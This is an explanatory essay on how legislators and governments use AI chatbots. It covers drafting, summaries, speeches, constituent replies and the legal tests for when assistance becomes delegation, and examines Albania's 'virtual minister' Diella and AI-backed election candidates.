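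Rosário, not ChatGPT, chose the problem and the remedy and put the text forward, and the council had full power to reject it. But his 49-word prompt could hardly have settled every detail of an ordinance, so the chatbot must have filled in some of them. The unanimous vote shows that a plausible machine draft can pass without raising suspicion, at least on a small and popular measure, but it doesn't show whether Rosário or anyone else thought about those details. Rosário could defend his secrecy by arguing that his colleagues judged the text on its merits, but the secrecy also kept them from deciding whether the draft needed a closer look than usual.

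Specialised drafting tools give the model more legal material to use. GENAI4LEX-B, a project led by Monica Palmirani of the University of Bologna, finds similar laws, relevant decisions of Italy's Constitutional Court and the references needed for a given bill. It also summarises committee amendments, and a separate logic program checks whether a bill fits a stated policy, according to the university's Unibo Magazine. Legal experts and decision-makers then judge the results.

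Palmirani (2026) warns in *L'intelligenza artificiale e Parlamenti* that a system with incomplete legal data can reach conclusions that are logical but legally wrong. For example, its data may not show that an emergency measure suspended a rule during the pandemic, or that the Constitutional Court struck the rule down. The Italian Chamber of Deputies chose GENAI4LEX-B as one of three winners from 28 proposals in July 2024. The winning projects inspired the three prototypes that the Chamber presented in July 2025 and then began testing in its offices.

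Such tools are still unusual. Of 38 parliaments that answered a European survey in 2025, 25 reported no use of AI in drafting amendments, and only three used it to check for errors or inconsistencies with other laws, according to Araco and colleagues.

Estonia's experience suggests that more parliaments should try using AI to check bills for errors. A mistake in the country's gambling tax legislation let online casinos avoid tax this year, which cost the state about €2 million a month. A member of the public found it with an AI program he had built by describing what he wanted to a chatbot. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to look for mistakes in bills. This is only one success, and Stokel-Walker's account doesn't give the number of false alarms the program raises. A program that looks for errors doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as one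 that writes clauses, though. It can be useful even if it is often wrong, because a drafter can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes and the casino error cost millions.

Drafting faster with a chatbot can lead to careless mistakes. The US Department of Transportation plans to use Gemini to help draft the supporting text for new regulations. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Stokel-Walker that a judge can strike down a regulation if the agency skipped required procedures. American courts don't review the drafting of statutes in this way, so a legislature has to catch careless work before the vote.

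### Explaining a bill

Most members can't read every bill, so they rely on notes and summaries. In 2025 New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested a system that writes a first draft of the note explaining each of a bill's clauses. The office was concerned about where its data would go and whether staff would rely on the system too much. The test was a proof of concept, so it doesn't show that the office uses AI for its published notes.

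Explanatory notes look like a safe use of AI because people can check them against the bill, though some bills make this harder than others. The Italian Senate is testing generative AI on what its staff call "mute" amendments, which consist almost entirely of changes to words in other laws. The system collects the laws that an amendment mentions, and the laws that those laws mention, then describes what would change. Araco and colleagues concede that officials have to check the result so carefully that it may take as much work as writing the explanation themselves. The Senate has also tried using AI to produce summary records of its sittings, but the results so far have not been satisfactory.

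Another experimental tool shows the current and amended texts of a bill side by side, with deletions in red, additions in green, and each change labelled with the amendment behind it. An official can then check each change without retracing every step the tool took. This seems a better use of AI than writing a fluent summary, which the official would have to check piece by piece and which can influence readers by what it leaves out.

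In one case in Washington, nobody seems to have checked a chatbot's text at all. In summer 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary. The summary's first line was garbled and included a time, 11:25 AM, and the words "Claude responded:". A staffer had copied a chatbot's answer into the public record along with part of the page around it. Luna replied on social media that most staff use such tools. She later told the Post that there was nothing illegal about using one for a summary, and House rules allowed it.

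The mistake shows that nobody read the first line of the summary properly before the office filed it. It doesn't show that Claude wrote the amendment or chose the policy. The garbled line describes something as identical to a bill from an earlier Congress. If that refers to the amendment, its substance predates the chat. Luna may have known exactly what she wanted to change, but other members had hundreds of amendments to get through and may have read only the summaries of many of them. An inaccurate summary without the stray label would have been harder to spot and could have done more harm.

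### Preparing speeches

For a speech, a staffer might give a chatbot the topic, a few facts and some of the member's earlier speeches, and get a draft for the member to edit. One Democratic aide told the Post that his office was exploring this so that the chatbot could write in his boss's voice. The House's version of Copilot helps little with partisan speeches because it won't criticise parties or politicians.

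Some legislators have been open about using AI to write speeches. On 31 May 2023, Senator Marco Lombardo gave the Italian Senate's first speech written by generative AI, after an AI company had helped validate it. Most legislators don't disclose their use of AI, so outsiders have to guess from the text whether they used it.

In September 2026 The Economist tried to measure how common AI-written speeches are. It used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check speeches, questions and comments of more than 100 words from the official records of several parliaments. In Canada's House of Commons, the detector flagged as much as 20% of what members said in late 2025, according to CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026). Canada had the second-highest rate in a comparison that included Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

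False alarms can distort this figure, as they can with constituents' letters. If the detector caught every AI-written passage but also flagged 10% of the human ones, the true share would be about 11%, not 20%. If it also missed some AI text, the true share would be higher. Running the detector on speeches from before ChatGPT's release would be a good test, because almost every flag would be a mistake. Parliamentary speech is formal and full of stock phrases, which might cause errors in a detector trained on other writing. Canada's official record also prints translations of speeches, and translation software could leave traces in the text.

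Canadian MPs have mixed views on using AI. The Conservative Sandra Cobena thinks everybody is using it and calls it a great research tool that must be used with care. Her colleague Luc Berthold also uses it for research and will keep a sentence it writes if the sentence is really good, though he finds that AI lacks the emotion of a Quebecer. Greg Fergus, a Liberal, sees no use for it in Parliament, where members are supposed to discuss laws and represent people. Another Liberal, Anthony Housefather, would prefer his colleagues not to use AI-generated text but doesn't object if they do.

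Ben Carr, also a Liberal, wants to speak in his own voice and would find a wholly AI-written speech "somewhat problematic", but he sees nothing wrong with using AI to collect one's thoughts. An AI detector can't make that distinction. It could flag both a member who debated every line with a chatbot and one who hadn't read the speech before delivering it.

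## When does assistance become delegation?

A member who debates every line of a speech with a chatbot may end up saying the same words as one who reads out the chatbot's draft without reviewing it first, but only the second has delegated the choice of words. Most uses fall between these two cases, and an office can delegate part of a task and keep the rest, so it helps to break the task into stages.

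### Four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. A machine can do a little or a lot at each stage.

One scale for automating the selection of a decision has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 the computer acts alone and tells the person less at each level, until it ignores the person at level 10.

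The step from level 5 to level 6 is a big one for an office because it changes what happens to replies when staff are too busy to review them. At level 5 a reply waits until somebody approves it, whereas at level 6 it goes out unless somebody stops it. A busy office at level 6 may therefore send constituents replies that nobody on staff has read.

The table applies the four stages to tasks from earlier sections.

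| Task | Gathering | Analysing | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing on a bill | Chatbot searches the evidence | Chatbot summarises it | Member decides how to vote | Member votes |
| Reply to a policy letter | Program finds the member's past statements | Chatbot works out what the writer wants | Chatbot proposes a draft, staff approve it | Staff send it |
| Casework queue | Program reads each email | Program estimates its urgency | Program sets the order | Staff start at the top |
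| Order of votes on amendments (Italian Senate) | Program collects the amendments | Program classifies what each would change | Program proposes an order, staff check it | Senate votes in that order |

In practice, the briefing may be riskier than the amendments, even though a person does all of the last two stages for the briefing and a program proposes the result for the amendments. The Senate's program follows fixed rules, and staff can see when it has broken one, whereas a briefing has no such rules.

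Suppose a bill would close railway ticket offices, and 60 groups send written evidence. A member asks a chatbot for a one-page summary, which covers only eight of the groups. It leaves out a group for blind passengers, who can't use the ticket machines. The member thinks hard about the summary for an hour and votes for the closures. If she had known about the blind passengers, she would have voted against. On the four-stage scheme, the chatbot only did analysis, but its selection of evidence determined her vote.

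An omission from a summary matters more the closer the member was to deciding the other way. If she had promised during her campaign to keep the offices open, no summary would have changed her vote. So the same tool, with the same instructions, can assist one member and come close to making the decision for another.

A human researcher also leaves things out, but the member can ask him what he omitted and why, and over the years she learns what he tends to miss. She can get some of this from a chatbot by having it list all 60 submissions with a line on each. At five seconds a line, she could skim the list in five minutes.

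The scheme has critics in its own field. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The levels are still useful for describing where in a task a machine acts, but they don't show who made the decision.

### How courts look for a decision

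Courts have had to answer that question more directly, because someone who challenges a decision may first have to show that there was one.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, where a law authorises it with safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. An organisation might hope to avoid the article by having an employee sign whatever the software produces.

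The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made that harder. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

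The court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had worked it out.

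The same gap could open in a legislator's office. Suppose a supplier's program ranks constituents' cases and staff follow the ranking. A constituent asks why she waited five weeks. The staff don't know how the program ranks cases, and the supplier says the office decides whom to help.

The ruling leaves open how strongly someone has to draw on a score. A high rate of agreement with a program doesn't show how heavily staff rely on it. If they accept 98% of its rankings, they may be approving everything, or they may be checking carefully and finding that 98% are right. Telling these apart requires looking at what staff did when the program was wrong.

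In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia faced a different problem, a letter that read like a decision although nobody had made one. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax, including about A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the tax office to waive. After some phone calls, an officer keyed details into a template, and a computer generated a letter that he didn't read before it went out. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on time, but the tax office later told him that he still owed most of the interest.

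Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision to waive the interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never considered whether to waive the interest. He wrongly thought he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare.

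The third judge, Duncan Kerr, would have held the tax office to its letter. He asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the outside world would take the letter for a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. In his view, the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because machines now make decisions without any human thought. Huggins (2018) makes a similar argument in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* and regrets that Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

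The computer in this case only filled in a template, which shows that an office can lose track of its own decisions even with simple software. Both opinions also seem right about a politician whose chatbot sends a letter, unread by anyone in the office, promising to oppose a bypass. The majority's reasoning explains why the politician never decided to oppose it, and Kerr's explains why the recipient should be able to hold the politician to the promise anyway. Unnoticed delegation is dangerous because the office then answers for a promise that nobody in it chose to make.

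### Passing on a power

Under an old rule of public law, a person who is given a legal power must use it personally unless the law lets them delegate it. In *Pintarich*, for example, the Commissioner of Taxation had delegated the power to waive interest to a Deputy Commissioner, and the officer could act in the Deputy Commissioner's name. In English law, by contrast, civil servants have been able to use most of a minister's powers without a formal delegation since the *Carltona* case of 1943, partly because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do.

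A minister can break the rule against delegation without formally transferring any power. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company had applied to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused the application under his policy of rejecting such requests whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge overturned the refusal because the agriculture minister had, in effect, made the decision. The housing minister was free to take advice, but he had committed himself to following it. An official with a policy of always following a chatbot's recommendation would be in much the same position.

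In Australia, a computer system needs express authority in law to make an administrative decision under legislation, according to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the country's federal laws. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that gave computers such authority.

Some decisions are better suited to automation than others. A program can check whether a form arrived within 28 days, for example. OPC's *Automated decision making* (2025) warns that Senate committees look closely at bills that would automate decisions requiring discretion, or let a system apply fixed criteria where each case deserves judgement on its merits. Its examples of hard questions include whether someone has made reasonable efforts and whether something is in the public interest, and most of a legislator's decisions are about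 the public interest.

### Which of these rules bind a legislator?

Data protection law reaches furthest into a legislator's own office. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that the petitions committee of a German state parliament had to comply with the GDPR, so Article 22 probably applies when a legislator in the EU ranks constituents' cases by computer, if the ranking affects people seriously enough. The article hardly applies to how a legislator votes on a bill, because a vote isn't a decision about one person based on that person's data. Britain has rewritten its version of the article, which now depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling.

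*Pintarich* and the rule against delegating a power concern people who exercise powers under a statute. They can bind a legislator who is also a minister, but they are only analogies for an ordinary member's letters, speeches and votes. Courts also generally stay out of how a legislature conducts its votes.

Legislatures' own rules sometimes make a similar distinction. When the US House allowed voting by proxy during the pandemic, an absent member had to give a colleague exact instructions for each vote, so the colleague cast the vote without deciding it. Germany's constitution says that members of the federal parliament aren't bound by orders or instructions, so they may take a chatbot's advice, but nobody can oblige them to follow it.

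Australia is about to regulate some assistance as well as decisions. From 10 December 2026, organisations under its Privacy Act must meet new duties to be open about automated decisions, as MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026) explains. The duties also cover programs that do something "substantially and directly related to making a decision". In its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), the privacy regulator (OAIC) was still asking the public what this phrase should mean, and it included a fictional borderline case about generative AI with human oversight. The Act exempts much of the political work of members of parliament, so for them this too is mostly an analogy.

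In Australia, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) on 7 September 2026. It would create a general framework for automated decisions by government agencies. People could find out that a computer had helped determine an outcome, and staff could override it. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

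### Is elected office different?

The law on delegation mostly concerns officials, who use powers that a legislature gave them. Several reasons suggest that elected members have less freedom than officials do to hand over decisions. But members already depend on staff, party whips (colleagues who tell them how the party wants them to vote) and expert bodies. An argument against relying on chatbots is too broad if it would also rule out relying on all of these.

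Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. If a representative may not give up his judgement even to his own voters, giving it up to a chatbot looks worse.

Whips are the hard case for Burke's argument, because many members vote with their party on bills they haven't read. A defender of whipping can reply that the member used his judgement when he joined the party, that voters saw the party's name on the ballot paper, and that he can still rebel. On this view, Burke allows a member to rely on someone else as long as he has chosen to and can stop. That would allow some reliance on a chatbot too. It might even favour it, since a member who used to vote as the whip told him is using more judgement if he now asks a chatbot what the bill does.

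In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that representatives should act in the interest of the people they represent and be responsive to them, which takes independent judgement. The representative, she wrote, "must be the one who acts". A representative who goes against constituents' wishes owes them a good explanation. Some theories define representation by voters authorising someone to act for them, and others by the representative having to account to voters afterwards. Pitkin thought that neither explains what a representative should do in between.

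Some members prefer to vote as their constituents want, and could use AI to find out what that is. They would still need judgement, because constituents' letters are a poor sample of opinion and most people have no view on most amendments.

The argument that voters never authorised a chatbot is weaker than it first appears, because they didn't elect the member's researcher either. The researcher may help because the member decides how much weight to give his advice, and she can do the same with a chatbot. A candidate could announce that she would vote as a named chatbot recommended, and voters who elected her would have agreed to it. The best reply is that they couldn't know what they had agreed to, since the supplier might replace the model halfway through her term with one that recommended the opposite on the same bill. Parties change their minds as well, but their leaders have to defend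 the change in public. The authorisation argument is much stronger against a member who follows a chatbot in secret, because her voters never had the chance to object.

Members also owe the public the reasons they acted on. A chatbot can write equally persuasive cases for closing a hospital and for keeping it open, so a fluent explanation doesn't show that the member had a reason.

A member can still use expert advice that she can't fully follow. A British MP may cite a forecast by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal watchdog, without being able to reproduce it. The office publishes its methods and its past errors, and a committee can question the people who run it. A specialised AI system could in principle earn similar trust through published tests and a good record, and a member could then cite its forecasts as evidence. If she says only that a chatbot recommended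 a decision, she gives constituents no such grounds for trust and no reasons they can dispute.

The last argument is that voters can remove the member but not the chatbot. They can't remove her researcher directly either, but he will often lose his job when she loses her seat. The chatbot may well stay, because her successor is likely to use the same one. If 400 offices in the US House rely on one model to brief them on a bill, and it misses the same objection each time, replacing a few members won't fix the problem. If 400 researchers wrote the briefings instead, at least one would probably notice the objection. An official research service can also mislead a whole legislature at once, but its named analysts answer to that legislature and can correct a report.

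Members who fear losing their seats may put off painful decisions about pensions or flood defences. A chatbot doesn't face election, which supporters of a larger role for AI could count in its favour. This is a good reason to ask for its advice on such questions, but a weaker reason to follow the advice automatically, because the company behind the chatbot has its own interests and voters can't remove the company.

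None of these arguments rules out help from a machine. Each would also count against a member who followed the whips or a chief of staff and was never prepared to refuse. Elected office differs from other public offices mainly in who can give permission to delegate. A legislature can authorise a tax office to let a computer decide, but a member would need permission from the voters, who can't give it unless they know about the arrangement.

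### A test for delegation

Three questions help to show whether an office has delegated something:

1. Could a person have decided otherwise, with both the authority and the time to do so?
2. Did that person have the means to know when to?
3. Can that person explain the result without citing the machine?

If the answer to any of them is no, the machine has settled at least part of the matter.

The housing minister in the gravel case fails the first question, because his policy had ruled out disagreeing with his colleague. The second question is harder for the bank in SCHUFA. It could have ignored a score, but it could hardly tell which scores to ignore without knowing how SCHUFA calculated them. The Australian tax officer fails the third question. He told the court he couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got into his letter.

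The third question is the easiest to cheat on, since a member can ask the chatbot for reasons and recite them. A follow-up question, such as what would have changed her mind, can help show whether she weighed the ticket office bill, because she probably can't answer it if she only memorised three bullet points.

Staff can also make decisions in advance. If they write a reply giving the office's opening hours and a program sends it to everyone who asks, staff have decided what those people will read, even though nobody looks at each message. This holds when the rule leaves little of the reply's content to the program. If the instruction is to "answer policy questions in the member's usual spirit", the program determines almost all of what the reply says.

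An arrangement can fail the test and still be acceptable. Offices can safely delegate many small matters if they do so knowingly and can reverse mistakes. The test is most useful for finding what they have delegated without meaning to.

### Ranking, recommending and sending

Suppose the office with 30 new cases a week and time for 25 lets a program rank them. Caseworkers have the authority to move any case up or down, but they can only tell whether a case should move if they open it. If they work from the top until time runs out, the program alone has decided which five cases wait. The ranking is only advice if they first look briefly at every new case.

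An office can test whether it has delegated the ranking of cases by looking at how it explains the order. A constituent further down the queue can accept or dispute "We phoned Mr Osei first because his eviction is on Thursday", but "The program gave him 82" doesn't give them a reason to assess. In the EU, the office should also check whether the ranking comes under Article 22 of the GDPR. A delay that causes somebody to lose their home would probably affect them significantly, while a delay in reporting a pothole wouldn't. Many cases also involve health data, for which the article sets stricter conditions.

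A chatbot that recommends how to vote raises almost no legal problem, because the member can still vote either way. The difficulty is that she may lack the time and information to evaluate each recommendation. Suppose she faces 12 votes in one evening, and the chatbot gives her a recommendation and a short reason for each. She knows three of the subjects well and decides those votes with the chatbot's assistance, disagreeing with it on one. She delegates the other nine decisions to the chatbot, because she follows its recommendations without looking further.

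She might otherwise have followed the whips on those nine votes, so democracy may not have lost anything. But when she follows the whip, her voters know whose line she took and can ask the party to defend it, whereas they won't know she followed a chatbot unless she tells them. She could ask the chatbot for the main arguments on each side, with links and no recommendation. She would then have to choose for herself, though the choice of arguments could still steer her, as the summary did on the ticket offices. When she has no time to study a vote, she may do better to follow a colleague who has studied it and can answer questions.

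An automatic reply with fixed wording can pass the test more easily than a recommendation on a vote, even though automatic replies look like the most extreme case on the ten-level scale because the program acts without asking anyone. If a member approves a letter on pavement parking and a program sends it to everyone who used the campaign's standard email, she has decided what they will read and can explain every line. If a chatbot writes a new letter for each person and sends it unread, nobody has decided what those letters say, and she has the tax officer's problem every day.

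Even with fixed wording, the program decides who gets which letter. In an office with 500 emails a week, a program that sorts 99% of them correctly sends the wrong reply to five people a week, or about 250 in a 50-week year. Some will have asked for urgent help and will think the office has answered. Each message can end with a line saying that a person will read any reply, but the office then has to make sure someone does.

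## What happened when AI systems were given political office?

An office that lets a chatbot send letters without staff reading them is delegating decisions without announcing it. A few politicians have instead announced that an AI system would hold office or make decisions, while people kept all the legal authority. The best-known example is Diella, a chatbot that the Albanian government calls a minister.

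### From help desk to cabinet

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for most public services. It helps people find the right service and get documents with an official electronic seal. By September, Diella had recorded 972,000 interactions, according to a government page quoted in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

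On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI minister, as part of his new cabinet. He promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible" (DW, *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister*, 2025). Corruption in tenders, the competitions for public contracts, is a serious problem in Albania. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites figures showing that 30 former senior officials have faced prosecution in corruption cases and that courts have convicted ten.

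The president's decrees of 12 and 15 September, which appointed Prime Minister Rama and his cabinet, didn't list Diella among the ministers. They made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister" and gave the chatbot no powers.

Three days later, Rama used his time in parliament to show a video of an avatar in traditional dress. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," a synthetic voice told the members. The opposition shouted and banged on desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had distracted the opposition, which ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's programme.

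The avatar had the face and voice of Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor. In December 2024 she had signed a contract that let the government use them for one year in the e-Albania assistant, and she says nobody told her about the ministerial role. According to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026), Bisha sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, the agency behind Diella and a private company for €1 million, and asked the court to stop them from using her likeness until it ruled. The government replied that her claim had no basis. Bisha said she had worried about what the avatar would say in parliament, and that people had been calling her "Minister Diella" in public for months.

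The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs e-Albania. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court put its director and deputy director under house arrest. By August 2026 both faced charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, although prosecutors hadn't yet indicted anyone, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors allege that officials rigged tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks. The contract to develop Diella isn't among the tenders under suspicion.

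Prosecutors also suspect that the group arranged the kidnapping of a technology entrepreneur in August 2025. He said his captors put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders, according to *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*. If that is true, a system that scored bids fairly wouldn't have helped him much, because the criminals were attacking the complaints process.

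### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike the lines about Diella from the decrees. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority.

In its announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), the Constitutional Court stated as a general principle that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible for them.

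The court explained why it couldn't review the decrees. It may review general rules, but these lines applied to one person, the prime minister. It may settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the 39 members weren't a party to any such dispute and hadn't lost a power of their own. It may check whether somebody is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found that Diella doesn't hold one. The decision therefore left the decrees in force without confirming that they were constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains.

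In its full reasons, published on 9 November, the court described Diella as an AI platform that has no legal personality and can't act independently. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court also set conditions for any public body that uses AI. The body must have a clear legal basis, especially where the output could affect people's rights, and must provide human oversight and protection against bias. It must also be able to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with the data. The official to whom the law gives the power always remains responsible and can't use the technology as an excuse.

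These conditions did not resolve any question about Diella, because the court never ruled on the merits. But they suggest how the court might treat a company that lost a contract because of a program's score.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted the court to rule on the merits, and argued that a minister must be a human who bears political and legal responsibility. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that they thought presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the law on how the government is organised, and so was not just a choice of image. Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had considered grounds that the members never raised. He warned that this could make it harder for others to bring those questions to court later.

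The majority accepted much of the opposition's argument by holding that Diella isn't legally a minister, but it treated this as a reason not to intervene. The dissenters have a point about the title, because someone who loses a contract and hears that "Minister Diella" oversees tenders may not realise that the responsible minister is Rama.

### What has Diella decided?

No public evidence shows that Diella has chosen the winner of a tender, or even scored a bid. In October 2025, DW found no sign that Diella had a real decision-making role, and the IT expert Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot".

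Rama's own statements support this. In March 2026 he set 2027 as the date for finishing the move to AI in procurement (NOA, *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama*, 2026). He later said that local experts had written 450 pages of specifications, that the World Bank had approved them, and that the government was ready to start building the system (*Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*). In November he announced that work on it was starting. The government plans to use AI in the new system to analyse risks and prepare documents, and to keep a virtual file on each business so that companies needn't collect the same papers for every bid (*Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*).

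He has also announced a second system, Gjoni, which will be used alongside Diella in procurement. In *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promises that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. This is a sensible safeguard, and a more modest promise than his original one that nobody could corrupt the tenders.

Diella may not be the tool that eventually handles tenders. Brojka understands that AKSHI will buy a different AI system for that, and she describes the prime minister's announcements as bordering on public relations. AKSHI didn't answer her questions.

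Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI to help draft tender documents, support auctions and monitor contracts. The amendments also allow the online complaints system to freeze and unfreeze a tender automatically, depending on the response to a complaint. If the system itself judges whether the response is good enough, rather than carrying out an official's decision on the complaint, it decides whether a contract goes ahead. Brojka finds the amendments permissive and general, and they don't specify which institution would be liable for faults.

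Rama says that a central purchasing body now runs tenders for the ministries, which used to run their own, and that the number of winning companies has risen relative to the number of tenders. Moving contracts away from ministers could account for both that rise and any fall in corruption, so even a marked drop in corruption this year wouldn't show that an AI minister works.

Diella has done more as an assistant. According to a November video message reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, it had handled more than 3 million interactions and helped with over 160,000 documents since the launch. These government figures measure use, not how often the answers were right. A new version lets people describe what they need in ordinary language, then opens the right service and helps prepare the document. That may save Albanians a lot of time, but an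 assistant could do all of it without the title of minister.

### Candidates and cabinet advisers

Others have claimed political roles for machines since at least 2017. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes several, including SAM, a New Zealand chatbot that its makers presented as a future politician and that became inactive in 2018. In 2023 Andrew Gray, a lawyer in northern England, promised to become a "superhuman" MP by using Polis, a program that finds areas of agreement among large groups. He got 99 of about 36,000 votes. That year Romania's government introduced Ion, which it called the world's first AI councillor, to summarise what citizens wanted. The prime minister's live conversation with Ion was apparently staged, and its website had stopped responding by early 2025.

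AI Steve went further than Gray's plan by giving voters a chatbot they could talk to. Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion at the July 2024 British general election. Neural Voice, which later built AI Mark, made the chatbot to discuss policy with residents at any hour and collect their ideas. Local volunteers would then score proposals based on those ideas, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament for the ones that most volunteers supported. Legally, he was the candidate, and nothing could have stopped him from breaking that promise if elected. He received 179 votes, about 0.3%.

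A month later, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. He promised to let VIC, a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's technology, make all the decisions while he carried them out. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a real person eligible to vote can run for office. Local officials put Miller on the ballot as the candidate. He got 327 of about 11,500 votes, or 2.8%. If he had won and kept his promise, every decision would legally have been his, but he would have failed the test for delegation each time.

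OpenAI also shut down Miller's chatbot during the campaign for breaking the company's rules on political use. The shutdown showed that a company in California could disable the system Miller had offered voters as a decision-maker.

Neither man attracted many people with the idea, but unknown independents usually get very few votes, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. The system's role is to analyse decisions as they come up and give technical advice, and he did not mention giving it a vote. Cabinet discussions are private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether ministers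 question the advice or simply adopt it.

| System | Title | Intended work | Who holds the legal authority | Practical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | "Virtual minister" | Helping citizens online; later, overseeing tenders | The prime minister and procurement officials | A busy assistant, with no known decision on a tender |
| AI Steve, Brighton | None; the name of a campaign | Collecting residents' views and ideas | Endacott, if elected | 179 votes |
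| VIC, Cheyenne | None; a candidate's promise | Making all the mayor's decisions | Miller, if elected | 327 votes |
| National AI System, UAE | Advisory member of the cabinet | Analysis and advice | The ministers | Influence that outsiders can't measure |
| Ion, Romania | "Councillor" | Summarising what citizens want | The government | Website unresponsive by early 2025 |

The systems' titles don't reliably show how much power they had. Of the five, VIC would have had the most influence in practice, though it had no official title. The UAE's system may come next, because it advises people who can act on its advice the same day.

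### Why someone might want a machine to decide

The better argument for AI decision-makers rests on comparing a well-built system with the people who do the job now, including those who take bribes, so the weakness of these projects is not a good reason to dismiss the idea.

Unlike an official, a program that scores bids doesn't need money, owe favours or fear for its family. It can also be more consistent. Two officials may give the same bid different scores, and one official may be harsher on some days than on others. A program with fixed rules and settings gives the same bid the same score every time. An auditor can also run it again with the company's name removed to see whether the name made a difference, a test that isn't possible with an official's judgement.

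Speed also matters, because patients suffer when a hospital needs a scanner and evaluating the bids takes eight months. A program could compare hundreds of pages of bids in minutes and leave more time for complaints.

The most ambitious version of the argument concerns representation. An MP who spent ten minutes with each of 75,000 voters would need 12,500 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, and many of the voters would change their minds in that time. A chatbot can hold thousands of these conversations at once. It could ask a night-shift nurse about a bill on care homes, explain the parts she hasn't heard of, and record what she thinks.

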